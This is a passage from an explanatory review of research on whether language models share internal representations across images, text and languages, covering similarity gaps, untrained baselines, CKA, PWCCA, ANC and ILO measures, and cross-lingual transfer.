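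The unpaired items are harder to tell apart than in the COCO test, since apples and oranges are both round fruits. However, the test covers only two concepts, and a model could sort them by colour alone. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but this reflects the hundreds of photographs of the same two fruits.

A second experiment covered more than 100 concepts. Wybitul and colleagues started with a grey image and changed its pixels in small steps until its vector at a given layer of Gemma had a high cosine similarity with the vector for a word such as "giraffe". They then asked GPT-5 to name what the image showed. If GPT-5 recognised a giraffe, Gemma's vector for the word must have contained information about how giraffes look.

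When GPT-5 was told the category, such as animals, it recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70 percent of the seasons in images made from layer 1 of Gemma. Guessing would get a quarter of the seasons right, since there are only four. Recognition fell to nearly zero in layers 15 and 20 and partly recovered in later layers for some categories. Without the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities, but the search for a suitable image may have failed, so this doesn't show that their images and names are unrelated in Gemma.

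Some of the images showed the written word instead of the thing it names. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many, so part of the success could come from a link between printed and typed words.

They find the early alignment surprising because Gemma's training never explicitly aligned images with text. But Gemma's image encoder is a version of SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions. Alignment at layer 1, before the language model has done much processing, is consistent with the idea that the encoder and connector produce it. This fits poorly with the view that early layers convert each data type into a common form, since much of the conversion for images seems to happen before those layers.

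### The modality gap

Even when a model matches images to the right words, the image vectors can be far from all text vectors. Researchers call this the modality gap, where a modality is a medium such as text, images or sound. It differs from the similarity gap, which is the difference in similarity between paired and unpaired items, and a model can have both.

A constant offset cancels out of the similarity gap, as it did for the two clouds on opposite sides of the origin in the first section. If all vectors have length 1, the gap equals the average of p_i · q_i, where p_i is the deviation of image i from the average image vector and q_i is the deviation of its caption from the average caption vector.

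Suppose, for example, that images have an average cosine of 0.9 with one another, captions do too, and the average image vector is at right angles to the average caption vector. The deviations from these average vectors then have an average squared length of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the similarity gap can be at most 0.1. Images therefore have an average cosine of at most 0.1 with their own captions, but 0.9 with unrelated images. If the two average vectors pointed the same way, the similarity gap could still be at most 0.1.

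This could reconcile results that seem to conflict. *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which image vectors were almost at right angles to text vectors when they entered the language model. Wybitul and colleagues found alignment at layer 1, but they had subtracted one baseline from the text and another from the images, which removes most of a constant offset. Their result shows that the deviations from these baselines agree, but images and words could still occupy different regions.

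Researchers disagree about what causes the offset. Victor Weixin Liang and colleagues described it in CLIP-like models in 2022 and attributed it to the random starting values of the two encoders and to the way training adjusts them. Simon Schrodi and colleagues have since argued that it arises because images contain information that captions lack, and Gideoni and colleagues agree.

Shanbhag and colleagues propose a further cause for models with a separate encoder. A word enters the language model as a vector that contains little information about its meaning in context, and the layers then add that information. An image patch has already passed through an encoder before it enters the language model. At the input of PaliGemma, they found that the closest vectors to a word were mostly variants of its spelling, while those closest to a patch showing a blueberry or a dog's eye came from visually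 related parts of the image. They also cite Benno Krojer and colleagues, who found that image vectors at the input resemble text vectors from later layers more than those from early layers.

If so, the usual similarity test compares images and captions at the wrong depths, because it takes both vectors from the same layer. In the early layers, the image vector is already fully processed but the text vector is not. A low similarity there might only mean that the model hasn't finished processing the text. Comparing the image vector from every layer with the text vector from every layer would avoid this problem.

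The rest of their evidence is weaker. To show that image vectors hardly change inside the language model, Shanbhag and colleagues copied hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured the change in the predicted next word with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.20 for image states and 34.23 for text states. But the model reads its prediction from a text position, so overwriting the text in the last layers destroys the prediction directly. Overwriting the image can affect the prediction only through attention from the text to the image, and little of that remains in those layers. The two divergences would probably differ greatly even if image vectors changed as much as text vectors.

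Shanbhag and colleagues also replaced some image vectors at the input with the vectors of similar words. The model's attention to those positions increased, which they interpret as a sign that text vectors need more processing. The increase could equally be because a word stands out among image patches. The experiments used 100 to 200 samples, and they note that they didn't retrain a model to test their explanation.

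### Concepts missing from the paired training data

The results so far fit two explanations of how images and text become aligned. Concepts may already have a similar arrangement in images and in text, so that training only needs to line the two up. This would explain why Chameleon has a similarity gap without CLIP's encoder, and why separately trained models match to some extent. Alternatively, the connector may work like a dictionary, learning where to send pictures of dogs because it was trained on many captioned pictures of dogs. In that case, the alignment would not be evidence of a wider shared space.

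The accounts differ on concepts missing from the image-caption pairs. Suppose the encoder can recognise zebras and the language model has learned the word "zebra", but the connector was trained only on pairs showing other things, such as horses, giraffes and stripes. If the encoder and the language model arrange concepts in the same way, the connector should still place a picture of a zebra close to the word "zebra". A connector that works like a dictionary would have no entry for zebras, because it could match only the concepts in its training pairs.

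Gideoni and colleagues ran this experiment with LLaVA. They replaced CLIP's encoder with one of the same size trained only to classify images, so that the encoder could not bring in knowledge of captions. They chose 15 concepts and trained three models, each without five of them, by removing every training pair that mentioned or seemed to show one of the five. They counted how often each model named the missing concepts when describing new images.

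| Training data | Images in which the model named the concept |
|---|---|
| Without the concept | 21.5% |
| Full dataset | 87.3% |
| Full dataset, with CLIP's encoder | 95.3% |

Models trained on the full dataset did well without CLIP, so a model can learn to connect images with words even if its encoder had no language supervision. But the connection mostly failed to extend to new concepts. When concepts were left out of the training data, much smaller models built on GPT-2 named them in only 1.2 percent of images, compared with 84 percent after training on the full dataset. Gideoni and colleagues' comparison didn't include a model that used CLIP's encoder and was trained without those concepts, so it's unclear how much CLIP would have helped.

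The mistakes suggest something between the two accounts. LLaVA described a zebra as a black and white striped giraffe and a pizza as a round pie. It placed the images in the right area of meaning but did not find the right word. Such a model would easily pass the similarity test, because an image of a zebra would be far closer to a caption about zebras than to one about a kitchen, but it could fail if the wrong caption mentioned a giraffe.

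Even the 21.5 percent may be too high. A stricter filter roughly halved the figure, so some images of the missing concepts probably remained in the training data. In an earlier run, Gideoni and colleagues removed "toothbrush" but overlooked the spelling "tooth brush". About 20 such pairs remained, which were enough for the model to recognise toothbrushes much more often.

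## Finnish-English models trained from scratch, and an untrained control

LLaVA learned to connect images with words from captioned pictures, and it mostly failed on concepts missing from them. Translated sentences might connect languages in the same way. Developers often add translations to a model's training text, hoping to bring its languages closer together, but outsiders can't tell whether this worked because they can't retrain the model without them. For *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) therefore trained four models that differed mainly in how many translations their training text contained.

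Each model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, and was trained on 200 billion tokens, 80 percent of them English and 20 percent Finnish. Translated pairs made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the text, depending on the model, and came in 60 formats, such as a request to translate a sentence followed by the translation. Apart from these pairs, Leino and Tiedemann kept English and Finnish texts in separate training sequences, so that the models couldn't learn from the two appearing side by side.

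### The similarity gap in an untrained model

Leino and Tiedemann used 2,000 translated news sentences for the similarity test and averaged the hidden states over each sentence's tokens. As a baseline, they compared each Finnish sentence with 50 random English ones.

In all four models, the average cosine similarity between translations rose quickly between layers 4 and 6, stayed high through the middle layers and fell sharply after layer 22. The similarity of random pairs rose and fell in the same way. Much of the rise therefore comes from anisotropy, the crowding of all vectors into a narrow cone, and is not evidence of a semantic hub.

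Translations were still more similar than random pairs, as the hypothesis predicts. But Leino and Tiedemann also tested an untrained model, whose weights were still at their random starting values, and it too showed a clear gap between translations and random pairs. They conclude that the gap in the trained models could come from a shared space or from tokens that the two languages have in common, such as those in names.

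### How shared tokens produce a gap

An untrained model gives every token a random vector. Random vectors with 2,048 coordinates, as in these models, are nearly at right angles to each other, so the vectors of two different tokens have a cosine of about 0. But a token that occurs in both an English and a Finnish sentence has the same vector in both.

Take an English sentence and its Finnish translation, each with 20 different tokens, and suppose that they share two, perhaps from the name of a politician. If all token vectors have length 1 and different ones are at right angles, then:

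- Each input vector is the sum of 20 token vectors divided by 20, so its squared length is 20/400.
- Only the two shared tokens contribute to the dot product of the input vectors, which is 2/400.
- The cosine is (2/400) ÷ (20/400) = 0.1.

A random English sentence that shares no tokens with the Finnish one has a cosine of about 0, so the gap is 0.1. If two sentences have m and n distinct tokens and share k of them, their cosine is k/√(mn).

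Tokens that nearly all sentences contain don't affect the gap. If every sentence ends in a full stop, the full stop adds 0.05 to the cosine of each pair in the example, whether or not the sentences are translations. The gap comes from tokens that translations share more often than random pairs do, mainly names, numbers and loanwords.

With thousands of sentences, even a little token overlap is enough to produce a detectable gap. The cosine of two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions typically differs from 0 by about 0.02, so an average over 2,000 pairs is accurate to about 0.0005. If only one translation in ten shared a single token with its partner, the average gap would be 0.005, ten times that error.

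The calculation applies to the vectors before the first layer, but a random network largely preserves the overlap in later layers. Each layer adds its output to its input, so the original token vector remains part of the sum. The feed-forward step gives the same output for the same input even if its weights are random. Attention with random weights is spread fairly evenly over the earlier positions, so it adds something like an average of the earlier tokens, which also depends on the words in the sentence.

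Leino and Tiedemann didn't test whether names were responsible. They could have done so by changing the names in one language, or by using unpaired sentences that contained the same names as the translation.

### Gaps without an untrained baseline

If a study reports a similarity gap without testing an untrained model, some of that gap may not come from training. How much depends on how many tokens the paired texts share. English and Chinese share few tokens apart from numerals, punctuation and some names and abbreviations in Latin letters, so Wu and colleagues' translation results are less exposed to this problem than a comparison of English with Dutch or Italian would be. Comparisons of programs that keep the same variable names in several programming languages are more exposed.

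Wu and colleagues took the vector from the end of a fixed phrase, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because attention in an untrained model would still carry a rough average of the earlier tokens to that position. The gap would probably be smaller than with mean-pooling, because much of the final vector comes from the phrase itself.

Subtracting the untrained gap doesn't correct for it. In a trained model with a random-pair cosine of 0.9, the gap can't exceed 0.1, even if every translation has the same vector as the original. The untrained example with two shared tokens has a gap at least that large. A trained model can therefore give translations much more similar vectors than an untrained model does without having a larger gap. Retrieval accuracy would be easier to compare, because it depends on which candidate is most similar, not on the size of the cosines.

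Shared tokens can also make vectors misleadingly similar, even in trained models. In one condition of *False Friends Are Not Foes*, two languages shared only tokens whose meanings differed between them. For distant pairs, such as English with Turkish or Swahili, the vectors of these tokens were more similar across the languages than those of tokens with similar meanings, by 1.0 to 1.6 standard deviations.

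### Comparing vectors after linear transformations

Leino and Tiedemann also used projection weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA), which measures how well two sets of vectors match after linear transformations. It starts by finding a weighted sum of the English coordinates and a weighted sum of the Finnish coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible over all the translated pairs. It then finds a second pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it runs out of dimensions. The score is

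(α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …) / (α₁ + α₂ + …),

where ρ_i is the correlation of the i-th pair of sums and α_i measures how much that pair contributes to the original vectors.

Suppose the English vector (a, b) always corresponds to the Finnish vector (2b, a). An English sentence at (1, 0) then has its Finnish translation at (0, 1), and their cosine is 0. But each English coordinate perfectly predicts a Finnish one, so both correlations and the score are 1.

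PWCCA can also give fairly high scores to unrelated data, because it searches over many weighted sums. With the 20,000 sentence pairs and 2,048 dimensions used here, two sets of unrelated random vectors would score roughly 0.3. Leino and Tiedemann therefore also computed the score for shuffled translations and the untrained model.

All four trained models reached about 0.7, well above both controls. This result, unlike the cosine test, is evidence that training gave the representations of English and Finnish something in common beyond shared tokens. The score rose fastest in the early middle layers, then stayed near its peak until layer 22. After that it fell only slightly, while the cosine similarity of translations fell sharply. The last layers therefore seem to move the representations of the two languages apart without removing much of what they have in common.

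### The effect of translated training data

The share of translated pairs made almost no difference to the finished models. Their PWCCA scores had the same peak and a similar pattern across the layers. When Leino and Tiedemann plotted the hidden states along the two directions of greatest variation, English and Finnish overlapped heavily in the middle layers of all the models, including the one trained without pairs.

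The models also differed slightly in other ways. The model without pairs had 4,666 neurons that were fairly specific to Finnish, about 3 to 4 percent more than the others. This is weak evidence that pairs make a model share more between languages, because the number of language-specific neurons grew in all four models during most of their training. In the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the model with the most pairs seemed to be the best at continuing English stories coherently when an intervention made it write in Finnish, but this advantage later mostly disappeared.

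Models can come to share representations between English and Finnish without translations deliberately added to their training data. Leino and Tiedemann suggest that a model with limited capacity may have to reuse the same parts for both languages. Alternatively, some translations may have remained in the ordinary web text, so even the model without added pairs would have seen a few.

The study covers one pair of languages and one size of model, with at most 5 percent translated text. Leino and Tiedemann expect the result to hold for other languages because English and Finnish are so different. But Finnish made up a fifth of the training text, and translated text might matter more for a language with very little text. Larger models or a much higher share of translated text could also give different results.

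Translated data can still be useful. *OpenSeal* (2026) further trained a language model on translated text in English and Southeast Asian languages. Replacing the translations with unrelated text in the same languages lowered the translation score from 31.1 to 22.0 out of English and from 38.0 to 23.2 into English, but didn't significantly change results on two tests of reasoning in several languages. In *MuBench* (2025), adding 10 billion tokens of translated text improved results, mostly in Chinese, but 40 billion tokens helped little more. Translated pairs may therefore teach a model to translate, or give it more text in its weaker language, without making its internal representations of the languages much more alike. The tokenizer may matter more for that similarity, since in the 39 small models in *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), languages were better aligned when each had a fairer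 share of the vocabulary.

### Models trained on a single language

If translated pairs aren't necessary, training on both languages may not be either. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using the Goldfish models, each trained on text in only one language. They compared models for nine languages, including English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi, which gave 36 pairs. In a sample of the training text for the eight non-English languages, at most 0.1 percent of lines were English.

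The cosine between vectors from two such models means little, because their coordinates are unrelated. If coordinate 5 of the English model tracks whether a sentence is about sport, coordinate 5 of the French model need not. Zhou and colleagues therefore used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities among vectors within one model with those within the other.

To compute it, one subtracts each model's average vector and takes the dot products between all its sentence vectors. This gives one table K for the English sentences and another table L for their French translations, in the same order. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

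CKA = (sum of K_ij L_ij) / √((sum of K_ij²)(sum of L_ij²)),

where each sum runs over all pairs of sentences i and j. If the same sentences are similar to each other in both models, CKA is high. It is 1 when the tables are identical or differ only by a constant factor.

Here is an example with four sentences in two dimensions:

| Sentence | English vector | French vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
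| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

Each French vector is the matching English vector turned by 90 degrees. Turning all the vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so both languages have the same table of dot products and CKA is 1. But every translation has a cosine of 0 with its original, and unpaired sentences also average 0, so the similarity gap is 0.

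Zhou and colleagues compared CKA for correctly matched translations with CKA after shuffling the sentences of one language. They also tested five models of about a billion parameters (English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian) that different research groups had developed independently. The table gives average scores in the last layer:

| Models | Vectors compared | Matched | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
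| Goldfish | Mean-pooled sentences | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Goldfish | Sentences, with later tokens weighted more | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Goldfish | Individual words and their translations | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Five independent models | Sentences, with later tokens weighted more | 0.71 | 0.18 |

Matched scores were higher than shuffled ones for every pair of models. They also tended to be higher for languages with similar grammar, such as English and German (0.82), than for distant ones, such as Chinese and Arabic (0.64).

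The shuffled control doesn't rule out explanations based on the statistics of surface tokens, although Zhou and colleagues argue that it rules out both these and explanations based on architecture. Two English sentences about dogs both contain "dog", and their French translations both contain "chien". Even untrained models would give the two sentences in each language somewhat similar vectors, so the English and French tables would match to some extent although the languages share no tokens. Shuffling destroys this match along with any match in meaning. Only an untrained control would show how much of the score comes from these repeated words, but the study compares trained models with shuffled sentences instead.

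The matched scores were almost constant across the layers, which would make sense if they depended largely on the words in each sentence. But they rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, so training must account for part of them.

Untrained controls are still unusual, but Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) included randomly initialised networks when they compared image models with language models in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They measured the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both models. For the best combinations of separately trained models, this share was just over 0.3 between images and detailed captions and about 0.5 between two models of the same data type.

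### The same layout in different coordinates

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much the vectors of one model had to change to match those of another. They fitted a rotation on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on roughly 1,000 others. After the rotation, the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation 88.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without it, which is close to chance. More flexible transformations brought the vectors closer together on average but found fewer correct translations.

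As in the retrieval test for code, success after a rotation shows only that the vectors have a similar layout. Two models have the same coordinates if they also use the same directions for the same meanings, and the semantic hub hypothesis requires this of the languages within one model. CKA measures only layout, and PWCCA is even less strict because it allows any linear transformation.

A rotated vector can carry usable information into another model. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, a Stanford project, took one model's hidden state for a word such as "France" and put it into a second model that was completing "The capital of Germany is". They converted the vector z with

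z′ = μ_B + sR(z − μ_A),

where μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average vectors, R is a rotation and s is a single scaling factor. Over 20 pairs of models, the second model gave the answer that belonged to the inserted vector, here "Paris", in a median of 41 percent of cases. This compares with 55 percent when they used the second model's own vector for "France", and at most 2.2 percent for controls such as random rotations.

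(Zhou and colleagues did a similar experiment with their single-language models and say that the German model's prediction changed to the inserted answer in 85 percent of cases. However, they counted every case in which that answer became more probable, even if it was still not the most probable one. Random vectors achieved this about half the time.)

If separately trained models can have similar layouts, a PWCCA score of 0.7 doesn't show that a single Finnish-English model puts the two languages in the same place. Translated pairs could also have affected the coordinates without changing the score. The plots in which English and Finnish overlapped are better evidence because they depend on the coordinates, although they show only two dimensions.

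A single model can learn the same layout twice. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models on two copies of English with separate tokens, so that "dog" in one copy and "dog" in the other were different tokens, just as "dog" and "chien" would be. They subtracted each copy's mean and compared the learned vectors of the tokens, not hidden states.

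They added invented facts to the training text to measure whether knowledge passed between the copies. The last column shows how much seeing a fact in the other copy helped, as a percentage of the benefit of seeing it in the same copy. For the other scores, 0 is the level expected for shuffled tokens and 1 means identical.

| Training of the 360-million-parameter model | Cosine of matching tokens | CKA | Cosine after a fitted linear map | Benefit of the other copy |
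|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | 0.012 | 0.682 | 0.560 | −2.6% |
| Separate tokens, with both copies mixed in 60% of documents | 0.691 | 0.841 | 0.755 | 71.8% |
| Separate tokens that started with identical vectors | 0.939 | 0.957 | 0.960 | 78.6% |

In the first row, the two copies have similar layouts, but matching tokens are hardly more similar than random ones. Facts learned in one copy did not help in the other (the negative value is probably noise). A 7-billion-parameter model had the same problem, with a CKA of 0.611 and a cosine of 0.013. When documents mixed the copies, the coordinates matched much better, and most of the benefit of learning facts in one copy carried over to the other.

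*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same in small transformers trained on artificial languages that shared their abstract structure but no symbols. The layouts of two languages became more similar with more training data. But a simple classifier trained on one language's hidden states failed on the other's unless the transformer had trained on some sentences that mixed the two. The fewer mixed sentences there were, the more training data the transformers needed.

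Leino and Tiedemann mixed English and Finnish only in the translated pairs, but real languages usually share some tokens, which could also align their coordinates. When Gaber and colleagues let their two copies of English share only the most frequent 2 percent of tokens, the benefit of the other copy rose to 59.9 percent.

This worked far less well between English and Arabic, which differ in much more than their tokens. Gaber and colleagues replaced Arabic tokens with their direct English equivalents where these existed, which covered 8 percent of the vocabulary and about a third of Arabic text. The benefit of seeing a fact in the other language rose only from 0.9 to 1.6 percent. Mixing the languages within documents raised it to at most 2.2 percent.

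## Twenty-one models compared on four measures of sharing

The scores in earlier sections can lead to opposite conclusions about the same vectors. For example, CKA can be 1 when the similarity gap is 0. One way to choose between them is to check which correlates with an ability that a shared space should give a model. If a model represents English and Turkish in the same way, a skill it learns from English examples should also work in Turkish.

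Holmström and colleagues made this comparison for 21 models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. BLOOM and Meta's XGLM were trained on a broad mixture of languages. Qwen3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 are newer and were trained on far more text. Meta's OPT was trained almost entirely on English, so it serves as a baseline. Every model processed the same 1,012 sentences in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish.

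The study did not include the difference in cosine similarity between paired and unpaired sentences among its four measures, so it can't show how well that test predicts a model's abilities. It does show how some alternative measures perform and how narrow the cone of vectors is in each model.

### The four measures

The first measure, CKA, compares the similarities among sentences in one language with the similarities among their translations.

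The second, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC), compares the languages one coordinate at a time. Take the values of coordinate j for all the English sentences and for their French translations, and let r_j be the correlation between the two lists. Then

ANC = (|r_1| + |r_2| + … + |r_d|) / d,

where d is the number of coordinates. If a coordinate has the values 1, 2 and 4 for three English sentences and 11, 12 and 14 for the translations, the correlation is 1, so a constant shift between the languages makes no difference. A rotation does. In the earlier example of four sentences whose French vectors were the English ones turned by 90 degrees, CKA is 1 but ANC is 0.

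CKA and ANC use mean-pooled sentence vectors. The other two measures use the hidden states of single tokens, 10,000 from each language, and ignore which sentences are translations of each other.

Nadav Shani and Ali Basirat proposed the third measure, a mixture-model score, in 2025. It keeps only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, enough to cover 98 percent of the variance. It then describes each language by a bell-shaped cloud with its own mean and spread. The score is the share of tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. It is 0 when the clouds are far apart and about 0.9 when all ten coincide, because a token then fits its own language best only one time in ten, by chance.

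The fourth measure is interlingual local overlap (ILO), which Bryan Wilie and colleagues introduced in *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (2025). For each token, it finds the five tokens with the highest cosine similarity among all 100,000. Two numbers then describe each language:

- The bridge score B is the share of the language's tokens that have at least three other languages among their five neighbours.
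- The reachability score R is the share of the nine other languages that appear among the neighbours of at least one of its tokens.

A language's ILO is 2BR / (B + R), and a layer's ILO is the average over languages. With 10,000 tokens per language, R is probably close to 1, so the ILO depends mostly on B. If R is exactly 1, an ILO of 0.63 means that about 46 percent of tokens have such mixed neighbours, and an ILO of 0.15 means that about 8 percent do.

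Two languages can pass the similarity test even if they form separate clouds on opposite sides of the origin. Their ILO would be 0, because every token's nearest neighbours would belong to its own language. But ILO doesn't measure whether neighbours have the same meaning. A model would score higher, for example, if it gave commas the same vector in all ten languages. A high ILO shows that the languages mix in the same region, but only a test with translations can show whether tokens with similar meanings are close together.

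### Predicting performance in other languages

Cross-lingual transfer means training a model on a task in one language and testing it in others. Holmström and colleagues trained every model on English examples of five tasks: reading comprehension, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering commonsense questions, classifying topics, and finding answers in a passage. They tested the models in up to nine other languages per task. A model's transfer score is its average result in those languages.

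The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the transfer score. The correlation is 1 if both rank the 21 models in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Measure | Rank correlation with transfer | With model size held constant | Tasks with a significant correlation | Significant within families | Without OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0 of 5 | No | 0.11 |
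| ANC | 0.84 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | No | 0.64 |
| Mixture-model score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 2 of 5 | No | 0.66 |
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.84 | 5 of 5 | Yes | 0.78 |

To test within families, Holmström and colleagues shuffled the transfer scores 10,000 times, only among models of the same family. If the shuffled scores correlate with a measure almost as well as the real ones, the correlation comes from differences between families, such as Qwen3 being better than OPT. Only 1.4 percent of the shuffles matched the real correlation for ILO, compared with about 40 percent for ANC. ILO was the only measure to pass all the checks, and Holmström and colleagues recommend it as the main measure of sharing.

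They also warn that the evidence is only correlational. Models in one family have similar training text, architecture and tokenizers, so the 21 models are closer to five independent cases. More varied training text could improve both sharing and transfer without either causing the other. All ten languages have plenty of text, so it's unclear whether ILO would work for languages that are rare in a model's training data.

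Model size confounds the link between ILO and transfer more than the table suggests. In BLOOM, OPT and Qwen3, ILO rises with each increase in model size, and larger models also tend to transfer better. Within each of the four families with several models, ranking the models by parameter count predicts transfer at least as well as ranking them by ILO. One of the checks holds size constant across all 21 models, and another removes differences between families, but the study reports no check that does both.

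XGLM is the exception to the pattern. Its largest model, with 7.5 billion parameters, has the lowest ILO in the family (0.24) and the highest transfer score (0.60). After training on the English examples, however, its ILO rose to between 0.42 and 0.53, depending on the task. Most other models changed much less. Training on English alone can thus change ILO a lot, and the value before training may not describe the model that was tested for transfer.

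The comparison of languages within a single model avoids the problem of size, because the model stays the same. In 20 of the 21 models, languages with a higher ILO also had better transfer, with a median rank correlation of 0.68. Controlling for the tokens that each language has in common with English hardly changed the result. ANC between a language and English did at least as well, with a median of 0.77, and even CKA with English reached 0.47. So CKA isn't useless, but it is a poor way to compare different models. (The amount of training text in each language could still explain much of this, since more text probably improves both a language's alignment and the model's results in it.)

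A weakness of the transfer score is that it measures accuracy in the other languages, not the share of a model's English ability that carries over, so a model that is better at everything scores higher. But English ability doesn't fully explain the differences in score. After training, OPT-6.7B answered 54 percent of the English reading questions correctly and BLOOM-7.1B answered 52 percent. In the other languages, OPT averaged 32 percent and BLOOM 41 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent.

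### Why CKA and ANC disagree

CKA and ANC start from the same sentence vectors, so the large difference between their correlations with transfer must come from the formulas. Holmström and colleagues attribute CKA's failure to anisotropy, arguing that the direction the vectors share inflates CKA scores. This can't be the full explanation, because their formula for CKA subtracts the average vector of each language, which removes any direction common to all sentences.

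CKA gives more weight to coordinates with larger values, so a few that vary a great deal could still dominate it, whereas ANC weights every coordinate equally. CKA also ignores rotations, so unlike ANC it doesn't measure whether two languages use the same directions for the same things. This may matter more, because a model that learns a task from English examples learns to use particular directions in its vectors. The skill carries over to Turkish only if Turkish uses those directions in the same way. Otherwise the skill may stay in one language, as facts did in the models that Gaber and colleagues trained on two copies of English.

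This would also fit the earlier finding, in *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers*, that strong alignment is more closely associated with transfer than weak alignment is. Strong alignment and ILO both draw nearest neighbours from all the languages together, but ILO doesn't require those neighbours to be translations.

### OPT and Qwen3 have the same random-pair cosine

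Holmström and colleagues also estimated each model's average cosine from 5,000 random pairs of hidden states. They mixed all ten languages when drawing the pairs, so about nine in ten pairs combined two languages. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the number of directions needed to cover 98 percent of the variance at the layer where sharing was highest.

| Model | Random-pair cosine | CKA | ANC | Mixture-model score | ILO | Transfer score | Directions |
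|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 1,702 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 2 |

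OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have a random-pair cosine of 0.99, but OPT has little overlap between languages and poor transfer, while Qwen3 has a lot of overlap and the best transfer in the table. In either model, we would therefore expect a raw cosine of 0.99 between an English hidden state and a Chinese one by chance, so that value doesn't show how much the model shares across languages.

If the baseline for whole sentences were as high, the similarity gap could be at most 0.01 in both models. Subtracting the baseline would remove the false impression of sharing in OPT, but the sharing in Qwen3 would still be hard to see.

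Models with the same value can also have very differently distributed hidden states. Once the average vector is subtracted, OPT's hidden states spread over thousands of directions, while almost all of the variation in Qwen3's lies along two.

A peak in the middle layers is no better evidence of sharing, as the Finnish-English models showed. In all 21 models, even the OPT family, the random-pair cosine exceeds 0.85 somewhere around the middle of the network. In most families it rises quickly after the input, stays high through the middle layers and falls sharply in the last two.

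Park and colleagues measured random pairs in ten other models, using the mean-pooled vectors of unrelated questions:

| Model | Random-pair cosine |
|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.79 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.89 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.98 |

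The two sets of figures aren't on the same scale, because averaging over many tokens tends to raise the cosine between unrelated inputs. In both sets, though, the baseline depends heavily on the model, so a cosine of 0.9 would be well above chance in Aya-Expanse but below chance in several of the Qwen models.

A narrow cone doesn't seem to harm the models. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 have some of the highest random-pair cosines and also the best transfer. It does distort measurements, by an amount that depends on the method. Subtracting the overall average from every hidden state changed the ILO of single tokens by at most 0.010, but changed it by up to 0.127 when Holmström and colleagues computed ILO from mean-pooled sentences, as its inventors did. The sentence version predicted transfer about as well (0.93), so a score can be useful for ranking models even if anisotropy distorts its size.

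### Hidden states that still identify the language

XGLM-4.5B and OPT score level on the mixture-model measure, although XGLM has far better transfer and almost three times OPT's overlap. To find out why, Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify which of the ten languages the input was in, using only a hidden state. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

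They trained one probe on the complete hidden state, one on the main directions, which cover 98 percent of the variance, and one on the remaining directions. The probe on the complete hidden state identified the input language correctly at least 96 percent of the time in every layer of every model. So all the models, even those with the most sharing, retain information about the input language.

In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, the accuracy of the probe for the main directions fell to about chance, while the probe for the remaining directions identified the language 96 to 99 percent of the time. In OPT and XGLM, the probe for the main directions did about as well as the one for the complete hidden state.

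This casts doubt on the high mixture-model scores. In Qwen3-8B, the method keeps only two of 4,096 directions, and these contain almost no information about the language. The ten languages' clouds of tokens coincide there, so the score is 0.90, the value expected if tokens were assigned to languages at random. The score would be the same however much the languages differed in the other 4,094 directions. In XGLM, the method keeps well over a thousand directions, some of which identify the language, so the score is close to 0 even though tokens often have neighbours in other languages.

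It may seem contradictory that a model can share meanings across languages and still keep the languages almost perfectly distinguishable. A small example shows that it isn't. Take two meanings in each of two languages:

- English: (3, 1, 0.1) and (3, −1, 0.1)
- Chinese: (3, 1, −0.1) and (3, −1, −0.1)

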